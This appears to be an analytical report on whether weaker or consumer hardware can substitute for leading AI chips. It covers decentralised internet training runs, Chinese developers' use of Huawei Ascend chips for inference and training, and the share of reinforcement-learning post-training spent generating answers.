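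Memory explains much of the hardware requirement. Each participant holds a complete replica of the model, and training a 72-billion-parameter model takes about 0.9 to 1.2 TB of memory at 12 to 16 bytes per parameter. That fits on eight B200s, which have about 1.5 TB, but would take 36 to 48 RTX 4090s, which would have to exchange data quickly with one another. A replica of DeepSeek-V3 would fill six to eight of the eight-GPU B200 servers, so each participant would need a small data centre.

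### Splitting the model among gaming cards

Pluralis Research instead splits the model itself. Its Protocol Models method divides the layers into stages that different participants hold, as in the households' pipeline. Epoch AI reports that Pluralis used the method to train a model with 8 billion parameters and, through a volunteer network, another with 7.5 billion.

The obstacle is the traffic between stages. Pluralis-8B represents each token as 5,120 numbers, and each passage has 4,096 tokens. Sending a passage across one boundary at 32 bits per number takes 671 megabits, or 3.4 seconds at 200 megabits per second. Sending the gradient back takes the same amount of data and time.

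In these models, each layer adds its result to a running list of numbers that passes through the whole model. Pluralis restricts every addition to a combination of the same 51 or so fixed patterns. A stage then only has to send about 51 numbers per token, one for the amount of each pattern, and the next stage can rebuild the full list exactly. This cuts traffic about 100-fold. The restriction is built into the model before training starts and leaves 8.6 billion trainable parameters in a design that would otherwise have about 12 billion.

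Avraham and colleagues used this method in an open 40-day run in May and June 2026. They divided the model into seven stages, with several cards holding a copy of each. Small programs called trainers, which needed no graphics card, sent each passage through one card per stage and back. The trainers gave more work to faster cards and skipped those that had failed. Each copy of a stage updated its own parameters without exchanging gradients with the other copies. Every 20 updates, the copies averaged 5% of their parameters in the background, so averaging all of them took 400 updates.

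This run is the main exception to the pattern of using leading chips. Of 330 contributing machines, 55% had an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090, both gaming cards, and 23% had workstation cards. The remaining 22% had the L40S, a data-centre card without NVIDIA's fast links. Pluralis excluded stronger data-centre chips to make the test harder. The run maintained about 170,000 tokens per second while machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

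The cards had a combined top speed of about 39,700 TFLOP/s, equal to that of 40 H100s. Avraham and colleagues found that the system processed 63% as many tokens per unit of that speed as a cluster of H100s training a Llama model of similar size. About 100 cards therefore did the work of 25 H100s, a rough substitution ratio of four cards per H100 for training. Arithmetic speed alone would suggest about two and a half.

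Four to one is a favourable ratio, but it comes from a small model and a system that still relied on a data centre. Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself, and it ran four cards in each of the other five. Only its own machines did the averaging, because a volunteer who left partway through it would spoil the result for everyone. If its cards in the middle stages were as fast as those at the ends, the volunteers supplied about 44% of the arithmetic.

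The volunteers' machines were not typical home computers either. Pluralis required at least 80 GB of main memory, a download speed of 200 megabits per second and a delay of no more than 80 ms. The median machine had 504 GB of memory and a 703-megabit-per-second connection, which suggests that many were rented servers with consumer graphics cards.

The quality comparison is also limited. Training error was only slightly higher than in a reference run in a data centre. However, the reference run used the same restricted model and the same partial averaging, so the comparison measures the effect of unreliable machines but not any loss of quality from the compression itself. The reference run also covered only the first 27,000 of 60,000 updates.

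Avraham and colleagues argue that larger models would be easier to train this way. If the lists of numbers a model passes between stages are twice as long, each stage does four times as much arithmetic but sends only twice as much data, so each unit of arithmetic needs half the bandwidth. Message delays also matter less when each stage does more work between messages.

That argument holds as long as a stage fits on one card. In the Pluralis-8B run, each volunteer's card held four layers. A single layer of DeepSeek-V3 has about 11 billion parameters, so its weights and gradients take 44 GB at FP16, nearly twice the memory of an RTX 4090. Several households would have to split each layer and exchange data within it, which the Pluralis run didn't test. Cards with 96 GB could hold a layer, but they are expensive workstation models.

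Adding copies of a stage also has a limit, because the copies drift further apart. Pluralis therefore decided against adding cards to the last stage, although it was the bottleneck of the run. In smaller tests, training got worse when fewer than about 85% of the copies took part in the averaging. For a similar reason, the company never admitted more than about 60 volunteers at a time. At the run's efficiency, completing 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months would take nearly 900,000 such cards.

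### Whether internet runs could catch up

Epoch AI asks separately whether decentralised training methods could work at frontier scale and whether anyone could gather enough chips. Discussions of the subject often mix the two questions.

INTELLECT-1 used only local steps and 8-bit numbers. Sending 4-bit numbers, and only a quarter of them, would allow a model eight times as large on the same connections. Under the usual rule that training data should grow with the model, that means 64 times the compute. Training during the exchange could allow a model about twice as large again, which would take four times the compute. By Epoch AI's figures, both changes together would bring a run like INTELLECT-1 to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, one-fortieth of the frontier in late 2025. This estimate is optimistic about the methods, and nobody has tested the whole combination at that scale. However, Covenant-72B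 has since used much stronger compression, so the methods could be pushed further.

Epoch AI's estimate conflicts less than it seems to with Erdil's view that ordinary computers almost certainly can't train a frontier model over the internet. The estimate starts from servers full of H100s, while Erdil was writing about home computers, which would have to split each replica over slow links.

Epoch AI is more doubtful that enough chips could be gathered. The compute used in the largest training runs over the internet grew about 20-fold a year from 2020 to December 2025, compared with 5-fold a year for frontier training. If both rates continued, the thousandfold gap in compute would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five years (Epoch AI says five and a half). Covenant-72B, trained with about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, did not exceed the range that Epoch AI had already reported for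 internet runs.

Epoch AI compared these networks with two earlier projects to judge how long the growth could last. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A hundred days at that speed would give 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the scale of GPT-4's training run. The Bitcoin network, whose members earn money for running specialised chips, has equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI data centre of about one gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

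From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that internet runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, which it expects to allow three to six years of growth at the current rate. But at 20 times a year, that growth would take only 1.3 to 2.8 years. Frontier runs would grow nearly 100-fold in 2.8 years at their own rate, so even a run on a network as large as Bitcoin's would be about 20 times smaller than frontier runs, before counting any penalty for extra replicas. This strengthens Epoch AI's conclusion that internet runs are unlikely to catch up this decade.

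Pluralis's founder had taken the opposite view in *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024). He argues that decentralized training faces no basic technical obstacle and that a network could gather far more computing power than any company. He points out that Bitcoin mining drew an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022, roughly 70 times the power of the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. He also argues that price matters less than it seems because customers choose the best model, so a network that trained the largest one could succeed despite being inefficient.

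His technical case has held up better than his case about scale. Pluralis-8B is evidence that gaming cards can train a model of several billion parameters at a tolerable loss of efficiency. To reach trillions of parameters, he suggests making the model very deep, so that more participants can hold layers. But data has to pass through the layers in order. At 28 ms between neighbours, the median delay in the Pluralis run, sending data forward and back along a chain of 1,000 participants would add 56 seconds of delay to each update. DeepSeek needed 20 seconds for an entire update. A network could compensate with larger batches, but only up to the size at which extra data stops helping.

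He also compares the M3 Max, an Apple laptop chip with 128 GB of memory, with the H100, which has 80 GB, and calls consumer hardware more competitive than people expect. By his figures, the laptop chip reads its memory at an eighth of the H100's speed. He leaves out arithmetic speed, which usually limits training.

The comparison with Bitcoin is about incentives, since Bitcoin's chips can't do the arithmetic that training requires. A Bitcoin miner can prove its work with almost no extra computation, and the network pays it automatically. A training network has to check whether each contributor's update helped and find money to pay for it before there is a model to sell. Long left payment and verification to later work. Covenant-72B has since done both, and had at least 70 participants over the whole run. Pluralis received requests to join from 612 internet addresses and admitted 208.

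## What developers short of leading chips have done

Chinese developers are the closest real example of buyers under a cap. American export controls keep them from legally buying leading chips, so they divide their work between the NVIDIA chips they can get and chips designed in China, mostly Huawei's. Their choices are good evidence of which work weaker hardware can take over, but much of what outsiders know about them comes from leaks, or from companies and officials with something to promote.

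### Running models on Huawei chips

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 models in April 2026 and said it had optimised them for Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (2026), an independent analysis. Shortly before the release, Liu reported in *DeepSeek's New AI Model Will Be a Victory for Huawei* that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's next chips to prepare for it.

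In September 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in a data centre under construction in Inner Mongolia. That may be more than in any single cluster of Huawei chips known so far. According to Mint's *China's Nvidia alternative?*, which summarises the report, DeepSeek wants the chips for running models. It had looked into training on Huawei chips but had no current plan to train on these, although Huawei designed the 950DT for both training and decode. Neither company has confirmed the order, according to Hardwareluxx. Huawei is short of memory, so filling the order could take more than a year.

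In December 2026, DeepSeek provided firmer evidence by publishing the code that runs V4.1 Flash, a lighter model in the V4 line, on Ascend 950 chips, along with figures from two hours of live service. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens per second. Prompts averaged 98,000 tokens, most of which the system had already processed and could reuse from its cache.

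DeepSeek also compared the 950DT with an unnamed competing chip. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, infers that it was probably a B200 or GB200, because Blackwell is the only NVIDIA generation that the code lists as supported. The table combines figures from that article, TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, 聯合新聞網's *陸算力助攻AI獲利爆發 德銀估推理API毛利率高達80%* and 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026). All of these figures originally come from DeepSeek's own disclosure.

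| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Rival chip | 950DTs per rival chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill (tokens per second, per chip) | 26,030 | 77,740 | 3.0 |
| Decode (output per chip, rival = 100) | 42 | 100 | 2.4 |
| Revenue per chip-hour (yuan, off-peak prices) | 117.9 | 318.1 | 2.7 |
| Speed of one answer at low load (tokens per second) | 332 | about 350 | 1.1 |

Revenue is a reasonable measure of useful output here because a customer pays the same for a token whichever chip produces it. By that measure, DeepSeek needs 2.7 of Huawei's chips to replace one Blackwell. TecnoAndroid gives a less favourable figure for decode, putting the 950DT at about 30% of a GB200, which would be a ratio of more than three to one.

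The 950DT has half the rival's memory bandwidth and less than a fifth of its arithmetic speed. If memory bandwidth alone limited the service, the ratio of the rival's results to the 950DT's would be two. If arithmetic speed alone did, it would be between five and six. The measured ratios for prefill, decode and revenue all fall between those limits, much closer to two.

The ratio also rises with the number of users, as the batch formulas predict. 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, a contributed article on a Chinese technology site, puts the 950DT 7% behind its rival with eight users and 64% behind with 256, or ratios of 1.1 and 2.8. The first ratio is lower than the difference in memory bandwidth would suggest, probably because the delay in starting and synchronising programs limits both chips when there are so few users, as it did in SemiAnalysis' tests of GLM-5.

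The 950DT does better in prefill than its arithmetic speed suggests, partly because of software. DeepSeek rewrote its main routines for the Ascend, including the one for attention, the calculation that combines each token with earlier ones. 赵 reports that this routine now uses 98.5% of the Ascend's available arithmetic capacity in prefill. The B200 runs it about 3.2 times as fast as the 950DT, although its peak arithmetic speed is more than five times as high.

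DeepSeek gained even more in decode. TecnoAndroid reports that throughput per 950DT rose from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens per second after DeepSeek improved its software and spread the model's experts over 64 chips instead of 32. Without that gain, the decode ratio would have been above six. Few developers have engineers who can do this work, but DeepSeek has now published much of the code.

DeepSeek's serving system also suits the weaker hardware. According to 卜 in *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架*, DeepSeek runs prefill on ordinary eight-chip machines and decode on groups of 64 to 128 chips with fast links. It keeps the reusable cache for three days for coding agents and similar software, and seven days for chatbots. Reusing the cache reduces prefill work, where the 950DT trails most. But the ratios for prefill and decode are similar, 3.0 and 2.4, so a service that reused less of its cache would not need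 many more Huawei chips per Blackwell.

Deutsche Bank analysts estimate that DeepSeek keeps about 80% of its revenue from this service after direct costs, 聯合新聞網 reports. They treat the figure as an upper bound for other companies, because DeepSeek probably pays Huawei less per chip than its competitors do. They also say that large pretraining runs still need leading foreign chips.

### How Huawei divides its own chips

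Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions partly out of necessity. According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies can't yet make enough high-bandwidth memory, so Huawei probably built the 950PR, the prefill version, with a cheaper, slower kind. It keeps its scarce faster memory for the 950DT.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. About 750,000 of them would be 950PRs, 430,000 would be 910Cs and 320,000 would be 950DTs. If the estimate is right, half of Huawei's Ascend output will be the 950PR, a chip for one phase of inference, and DeepSeek's order for 160,000 950DTs would take half of a year's supply of that chip.

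Huawei's use of a chip with weak memory in this design is evidence that such chips can do useful inference. It doesn't show that inference in general is easy, because decode still requires the 950DT.

### Training on weaker chips

The record in training is more mixed. The table lists the main cases and the kind of evidence behind each.

| Work | Chips | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining (2024) | 2,048 NVIDIA H800s | Completed | Company's technical report |
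| DeepSeek R2, training (2025) | Huawei Ascend | Failed | Leak |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, post-training (June 2026) | At least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs | Completed | Claim by Huawei and partners |
| Meituan LongCat 2.0, pretraining (June 2026) | Over 50,000 domestic chips | Completed | Company claim, judged feasible by an independent analyst |
| DeepSeek V5, pretraining | Ascend 950 | Planned | Leak |

DeepSeek-V3 is the best documented case, but DeepSeek only had to work around the H800's slower links to train it. Developers who train on Ascend chips also have to cope with slower arithmetic and less mature software.

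DeepSeek's first attempt to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips seems to have failed because of the software. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek was trying to train R2, the planned successor to its R1 reasoning model. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to NVIDIA. The story first appeared in the press in August 2025 and rests on unnamed sources. Epoch AI uses it to illustrate how far Huawei's programming tools trail NVIDIA's, so the failure may reflect the state of those tools in 2025 more than the chips themselves.

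DeepSeek then seems to have sought leading chips. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a claim from unnamed sources that the company was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwells. The sources said the chips first went into data centres in countries where NVIDIA may sell them, and that after inspectors had checked the sites, workers dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China.

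That model may have been V4, which came out four months later. Cunningham notes that Reuters reported some use of Ascend chips in V4's training, but nobody has said at which stage. He concludes that the evidence does not show that DeepSeek pretrained V4 on Huawei hardware.

### Post-training on a thousand chips

In June 2026 a team made up of Huawei, research institutes in Shenzhen and a local university campus said it had completed post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Ascend 910C chips. DeepSeek was not part of the team. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, traces the claim to a social media post by the Shenzhen city government.

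The post describes the work as "full-parameter" post-training, meaning that the team updated every weight in the model, which makes the job resemble pretraining. Fine-tuning only a small part of a model needs much less memory and communication. According to the post, the full-parameter work required several times as much computation and communication as inference.

A thousand Ascend 910Cs have enough memory to post-train V4-Pro. At 12 to 16 bytes per parameter, one replica takes 19 to 26 TB, and the chips have 128 TB between them, enough for five or six replicas before counting intermediate results. The same cluster would be far too slow to pretrain the model in a reasonable time. If the claim is accurate, the result therefore supports the view that weaker chips can do post-training.

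The 910C also has no native FP8, as Cunningham points out. This matters less in inference than in training because the chip, like the A100, can run models in 8-bit integers but has to train at 16 bits. The 950 series supports FP8.

### LongCat 2.0

The strongest evidence that Chinese chips can pretrain a large model comes from Meituan, best known for food delivery. In June 2026 it said it had trained LongCat 2.0, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. Meituan did not name the chip, but Cunningham narrows it down using a remark that memory was the main bottleneck because the chips had less than the H800's 80 GB. That rules out the Ascend 910C and the 950 series, and suggests the older Ascend 910B, which has 64 GB, or a similar chip.

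Meituan designed its LongCat model and training cluster around the limits of its hardware. LongCat uses about 48 billion parameters per token on average, so it needs much less computation than its total size suggests. Meituan split the work across chips in six ways, including by experts, by data and by layers. It grouped the machines into units of up to 48, with fast links inside each unit, and says this layout raised training speed by about 30%.

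Cunningham estimates the computation with the usual rule of thumb, counting only active parameters:

6 × 48 billion parameters × 35 trillion tokens ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

He then assumes that the chips reach 30% of their top speed while they are working, the figure Huawei reported for training its own model, Pangu Ultra, on about 6,000 Ascends. He also assumes that failures and restarts leave between 40% and 75% of the total time useful. His central estimate is 1.7 million chip-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips.

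By that estimate, each chip averaged about 68 TFLOP/s over the whole run, compared with about 390 TFLOP/s for each H800 that DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3. About 9,000 H800s running at that rate could have trained LongCat in the same 33 days. Meituan therefore needed between five and six domestic chips to match one H800, which is itself a weakened version of a chip from 2022.

Outsiders can't check how smoothly the run went. Meituan says the run finished without a return to an earlier saved version or an unrecoverable jump in prediction error. The company has not disclosed how long training took, how often chips failed or how much time it lost. Cunningham finds the account technically feasible and internally consistent. He also cites independent benchmarks that put LongCat near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, and well below the leading models.

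The run used nearly three times the compute of DeepSeek-V3, but only about a sixtieth of the 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI's figures imply for frontier models in late 2025. It shows that weaker data-centre chips can train a model with a frontier-size parameter count. It is still unknown whether they can stay synchronised through a run sixty times longer or on a cluster sixty times larger.

There is less evidence about Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5. Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push* reports that the company has completed a data centre designed for Chinese-made processors. The data centre could be used to train models or only to run them, so its completion doesn't show which work the chips will do.

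### DeepSeek's plan for V5

Within two months of the report about Inner Mongolia, leaks pointed to a different training plan for DeepSeek. In October 2026 The Information reported that DeepSeek aims to start training on the 950DT as early as the end of the year. According to Exame's *DeepSeek ajuda Huawei a desenhar chips* (2026), which summarises that report, Huawei engineers work in DeepSeek's offices and take its suggestions on how the chips should calculate and exchange data.

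In November, the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily cited several industry sources as saying that DeepSeek plans to train V5, its next generation of models, on Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). The plan is for pretraining, and DeepSeek had until then used Ascend mainly for inference, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek V5预训练计划采用华为昇腾芯片* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, expects the Ascend 950 to be the core training hardware, possibly in 2027.

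DeepSeek has published some of the tools it would need to train models on Huawei's Ascend chips. Its library for exchanging data between the experts in a mixture-of-experts model now reaches 90 to 95% of the hardware's physical limit on groups of 8 to 32 chips, according to 赵. Exame cautions that DeepSeek measured its results on a hand-tuned experimental setup, and that tests of single components don't show how fast a complete model would train. A group of 32 chips is also far smaller than a pretraining cluster, where failures and slow chips become the main difficulty.

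If the plan goes ahead, it will be a better test than LongCat, because DeepSeek has trained similar models on NVIDIA chips and can compare the two. Until then, the plan is evidence only that DeepSeek considers the idea worth trying again after the failure with R2.

### How many Ascends replace one Blackwell

Cunningham's analysis began with a leaked transcript of a private meeting in July 2026 between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to roughly 4,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwells. Cunningham tested this four-to-one ratio separately for memory, inference and training, using the GB300, a late version of Blackwell, as the reference chip.

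According to the specifications, a GB300 has about twice the memory capacity and bandwidth of a 950DT. It is about five times as fast at arithmetic in comparable number formats.

For inference, Cunningham modelled how many tokens 16,000 Ascend chips could process if they served DeepSeek-V4-Pro, counting both prompts and answers. He got 6.9 trillion tokens a day in theory, and 3.1 to 4.8 trillion after allowing for downtime and uneven demand. He compared this with a rack of 72 GB300s that processed about 79 billion tokens a day in the InferenceX benchmark. Per chip, the GB300 processed 2.5 times as many tokens as the Ascend would in theory, and 3.7 to 5.7 times as many as it would after those allowances.

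This comparison is rough, because the benchmark used faster settings, shorter prompts and software written for NVIDIA's chips. A separate version of the model, covering V4 Flash, V4 Pro and LongCat 2.0, gives a ratio of 2.9 to 3.3 for the 950DT. Cunningham's final estimate for inference is three to five. DeepSeek's production figures, published several months later, give a ratio of 2.7 against what was probably a slightly older Blackwell. This suggests that the low end of his range is more accurate for a developer that tunes its software well.

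Cunningham estimates that it takes eight to ten Ascend chips to replace one GB300 in frontier training. The difference in arithmetic speed accounts for a factor of about five. The rest comes from the Ascend chips reaching a smaller share of their top speed and losing more time to communication, failures and restarts.

He uses Kimi K3 as an example, Moonshot's model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. Moonshot has not published the amount of training data, so he assumes the 35 trillion tokens used for LongCat and estimates that training took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A cluster of 50,000 950DTs would need about 49 days, while 50,000 GB300s could in theory finish in about five. Each 950DT would average 113 TFLOP/s, or 11% of its top speed at FP8, whereas DeepSeek's H800s reached about 20% of theirs.

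The range of eight to ten understates the uncertainty. Depending on the assumptions about utilisation and lost time, Cunningham's estimate for the 950DT cluster runs from 33 to 146 days, while the GB300s stay at five days, which gives ratios from about 7 to 29. Even the lowest of these is higher than his estimate for inference, so the finding that Huawei is further behind in training is more reliable than the size of the gap.

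By Cunningham's ratios, the 160,000 Ascend 950DTs ordered for Inner Mongolia would do the work of 32,000 to 53,000 GB300s in inference, but only 16,000 to 20,000 in frontier training.

Electricity use narrows the gap in inference further for the 950DT. Cunningham estimates that it uses about as much energy per generated token as the GB300, although the buyer still needs more chips, racks and network equipment. The older 910C uses roughly three times as much. A buyer of older hardware can therefore face a much higher power bill even when the chips are cheap.

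### A difference in cost

If Meituan's account is accurate, weaker chips can pretrain a very large model, but making up for their weakness takes more resources in training than in inference. To match leading chips, a Chinese developer needs two or three times as many weaker chips for inference and perhaps eight or ten times as many for frontier training. Training also takes more engineering and carries a higher risk of failure, as DeepSeek found with R2.

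Developers may still be unable to get enough of these weaker chips, because Huawei makes too few. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million chips with the combined arithmetic capacity of 880,000 H100s, while NVIDIA will make about 5.9 million with the capacity of 23 million H100s. That puts Huawei's capacity at less than 4% of NVIDIA's, and no more than 6% within Epoch AI's uncertainty range. Even this depends on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before export controls tightened in December 2024, or smuggled in later. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028.

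At the speed Cunningham assumes for the 950DT, a three-month training run of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 680,000 chips, more than twice as many 950DTs as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. A developer would have to collect them all before starting the run, whereas an inference service can start with a few racks and grow as more arrive.

Buyers can also cover part of a shortage of inference capacity by mixing suppliers. Cunningham cites an estimate that Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, shipped 142,000 accelerators in 2025, and several smaller companies have sold tens of thousands. These chips use different software, number formats and links, so a developer can't simply combine them into one synchronised training cluster. But it can give them separate jobs, such as inference, evaluations and small experiments, and save a large uniform cluster for pretraining.

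The weaker chips in these cases are all built for data centres and have fast links. The 950DT can exchange up to 2 TB/s with other chips, more than thirty times as much as an RTX 4090. The Chinese cases are therefore not evidence that consumer cards could train large models at a similar penalty. Huawei's fast links also connect hundreds of chips, which probably helps its weaker processors in both decode and training.

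Politics also affects which chips developers choose. According to Outlook Business, Beijing encourages Chinese AI companies to use domestic processors, so they might not have moved inference to Ascend if they could choose freely. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2027 or 2028, partly because of that pressure and partly because it can't buy enough computing power elsewhere. DeepSeek faced the same pressure over training but kept its main training runs on NVIDIA chips until at least September 2026.

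## How much of building a model is itself inference

Weaker chips hurt training more than inference. This difference matters for policy mainly if training creates new capabilities and inference only delivers them to users. That was roughly true when a model came mostly from one pretraining run, but developers now do a lot of work before release that uses chips the way inference does.

### One cycle of reinforcement learning

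Reinforcement learning repeats four steps:

1. The trainer, a group of chips that holds the master copy of the model, sends the current weights to the machines that will generate answers.
2. Those machines write several answers to each problem.
3. A program, or another model, scores every answer.
4. The trainer updates the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

In GRPO, a widely used method, the trainer judges each answer against the others in its group, meaning the answers to the same problem:

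advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, and correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update then makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

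Separate weak machines can generate and score answers. As in ordinary inference, the machines that write answers don't need to communicate with one another. Ordinary processors can check a sum or run a program against its tests. Updating the model has the same hardware requirements as pretraining, on a smaller scale.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a Prime Intellect run that divided the work this way. The run started from QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. A central cluster updated the model, and outside contributors generated the answers on more than 800 nodes, by Epoch AI's count. In each round, the contributors generated 16 answers to each of 256 mathematics or coding problems, and the cluster made eight updates from them.

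Sending 62 GB of weights to everyone took 14 minutes on average. Collecting enough checked answers for the next round then took another 22 minutes in the experiment with shorter answers and 29 minutes in the one with longer answers. The trainer needed 21 or 22 minutes per round, so it would have been idle more than 60% of the time if it had waited. Prime Intellect instead let contributors generate answers with weights that were two rounds old. In an earlier test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using weights up to four rounds old had not slowed learning.

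Jaghouar and colleagues report that generation took about 4.5 times as many FLOP as training. That is hard to reconcile with the usual estimate that generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter and training on it takes six. At those rates, the contributors would have had to generate more than 13 tokens for every one the trainer used. The run did discard groups whose answers all scored the same, but probably not that many. The figure may count what the chips could have computed in the time rather than what they did compute.

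Generation can occupy most of the chips even when it does the smaller share of the arithmetic, because memory bandwidth usually limits decode.

### The share at larger scale

Several 2026 papers give the split for other runs. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from the open-model developer Reflection, covers the largest of these runs. *Gumbel Substitution*, by Fanucci and El Hassani, cites figures from another large run. *Miles v0.1* and *PEARL* describe software for reinforcement learning, and *CantoneseLLM v2* describes a small project to teach models to reason in Cantonese.

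| Run | Model size (parameters) | Generating answers | Updating the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 501 billion | 8,576 GPUs | 1,920 GPUs |
| Run cited by Fanucci and El Hassani | Not given | 4,096 chips | 768 chips |
| Miles | 744 billion | 32 GPUs | 32 GPUs |
| PEARL | 8 billion | 82% of the time, on four times as many GPUs | Not given |
| CantoneseLLM, first stage | 30 billion | 23% of the time | 41% of the time |
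| CantoneseLLM, second stage | 30 billion | 87% of the time | Not given |

The two large runs used 82% and 84% of their chips for generation. Answer length explains part of the variation. In the Cantonese project, updates to the 30-billion-parameter model took more time than generation at first, but in the second stage, when answers averaged about 3,700 tokens, generation took nearly all the time. That stage used 1,697 GPU-hours, compared with 327 for all the project's other kinds of training.

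The split in Miles was even because the trainer needed 32 GPUs just to hold one replica of the model and its optimizer data, however few answers it had to learn from. A developer with more GPUs can put most of the additional ones on generation, so the generation share tends to rise with the size of the run. According to the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), the share also depends on the task, the number of answers per problem and the cost of scoring.

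Reflection pretrained Beam on 6,144 GPUs in just under four weeks, then ran reinforcement learning for four weeks on up to 10,496 GPUs of the same type. If reinforcement learning used all 10,496 GPUs throughout, generating answers took about half of the GPU time across both stages. The GPUs that updated the model numbered fewer than a third of those used for pretraining.

### Generating answers on weaker chips

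Reflection used NVIDIA's GB300 for everything, so its run shows how much of the work is generation, but not how well weaker chips do it. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an 8-billion-parameter model on three kinds of chip. The table uses the paper's rental prices and specifications for each chip to calculate the cost of matching one H800.

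| Chip | Rent per hour | Chips (and hourly rent) to match the H800's memory bandwidth | Chips (and hourly rent) to match its arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| BI-V150 | $0.22 | 4.2 ($0.92) | 10.3 ($2.27) |
| A910X | $0.67 | 1.7 ($1.16) | 3.2 ($2.12) |
| H800 | $2.00 | 1 ($2.00) | 1 ($2.00) |

At these rents, arithmetic costs no less on the weaker chips, but memory bandwidth costs about half as much. *SortedRL* (2026) also identifies memory bandwidth as the main limit on generating answers. A cap would probably push these rents up.

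The weakest chip, the BI-V150, falls further behind as conversations grow longer. Li and colleagues therefore wrote software that moves long conversations to the chips with the most memory bandwidth and gives the others large batches of short ones. It raised output by up to 48% over the best rival scheduler, and the slowest answers finished up to 64% sooner.

Different chips can also round numbers differently, so two machines with the same weights sometimes choose different tokens, and these small differences add up. In Fanucci and El Hassani's tests, training on answers from badly mismatched machines made a 2-billion-parameter model collapse. A model picks each token partly by chance, so in their remedy the coordinator fixes the random numbers in advance. The trainer uses the same numbers to work out which token its own copy of the model would have picked at each point. Where the tokens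 differ, it trains on its own choice.

Fanucci and El Hassani used this method to train a 9-billion-parameter model for 11 days on answers from 161 contributor accounts. The trainer replaced only 1.2% of the tokens, and the model improved on all eight held-out tests. Five types of card matched the trainer's choices about equally well in the laboratory, but models rounded to 4 bits fell below the 90% agreement that the network requires. The ten households that fit DeepSeek-V3 onto 16 gaming cards by rounding it to 4 bits would fail that check, and would need roughly twice as many cards to run it at 8 bits.

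Reflection's run points to further problems for weak or scattered hardware. Its system reused over 94% of the text it had already processed, yet for much of the run it still had to read more new input than it generated. One reason is that a KV cache works only with the weights that produced it, so after each update the system recomputes a conversation's cache at the next turn. An ordinary service never has to do this. Reading input depends more on arithmetic than generating output does, and arithmetic is where export-grade chips are weakest. Reflection cautions that it counted tokens and did not measure the computation they required.

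The other problem is delivering the weights. Reflection's machines took 12 seconds to pick up new weights. At the speed Prime Intellect achieved over the internet, sending Beam at 8 bits per parameter would take nearly two hours. Rounds would have to be longer, or contributors would have to work with much older weights than anyone has tested in these runs.

None of this affects a developer whose weaker chips are in its own data centre. It can even borrow chips that are serving users, as *ROSE* (2026) proposes. A failure in the machines that generate answers also does less damage than one in the trainer. At Reflection, those machines could recover on their own, while a trainer failure forced the whole job to restart from a saved copy.

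### Synthetic data, evaluation and distillation

Other parts of development also mostly involve running finished models. Developers generate synthetic data, such as worked solutions for later training, as Prime Intellect's contributors did in SYNTHETIC-2. They also run each candidate model through thousands of test problems. Cunningham considers this work, like reinforcement learning, similar to inference because independent copies of a model can do it. He concludes that DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascend chips could plausibly handle its current user traffic and much of its post-training. The Shenzhen team claimed to have used Ascends for the heavier part of V4-Pro's post-training, updating the weights.

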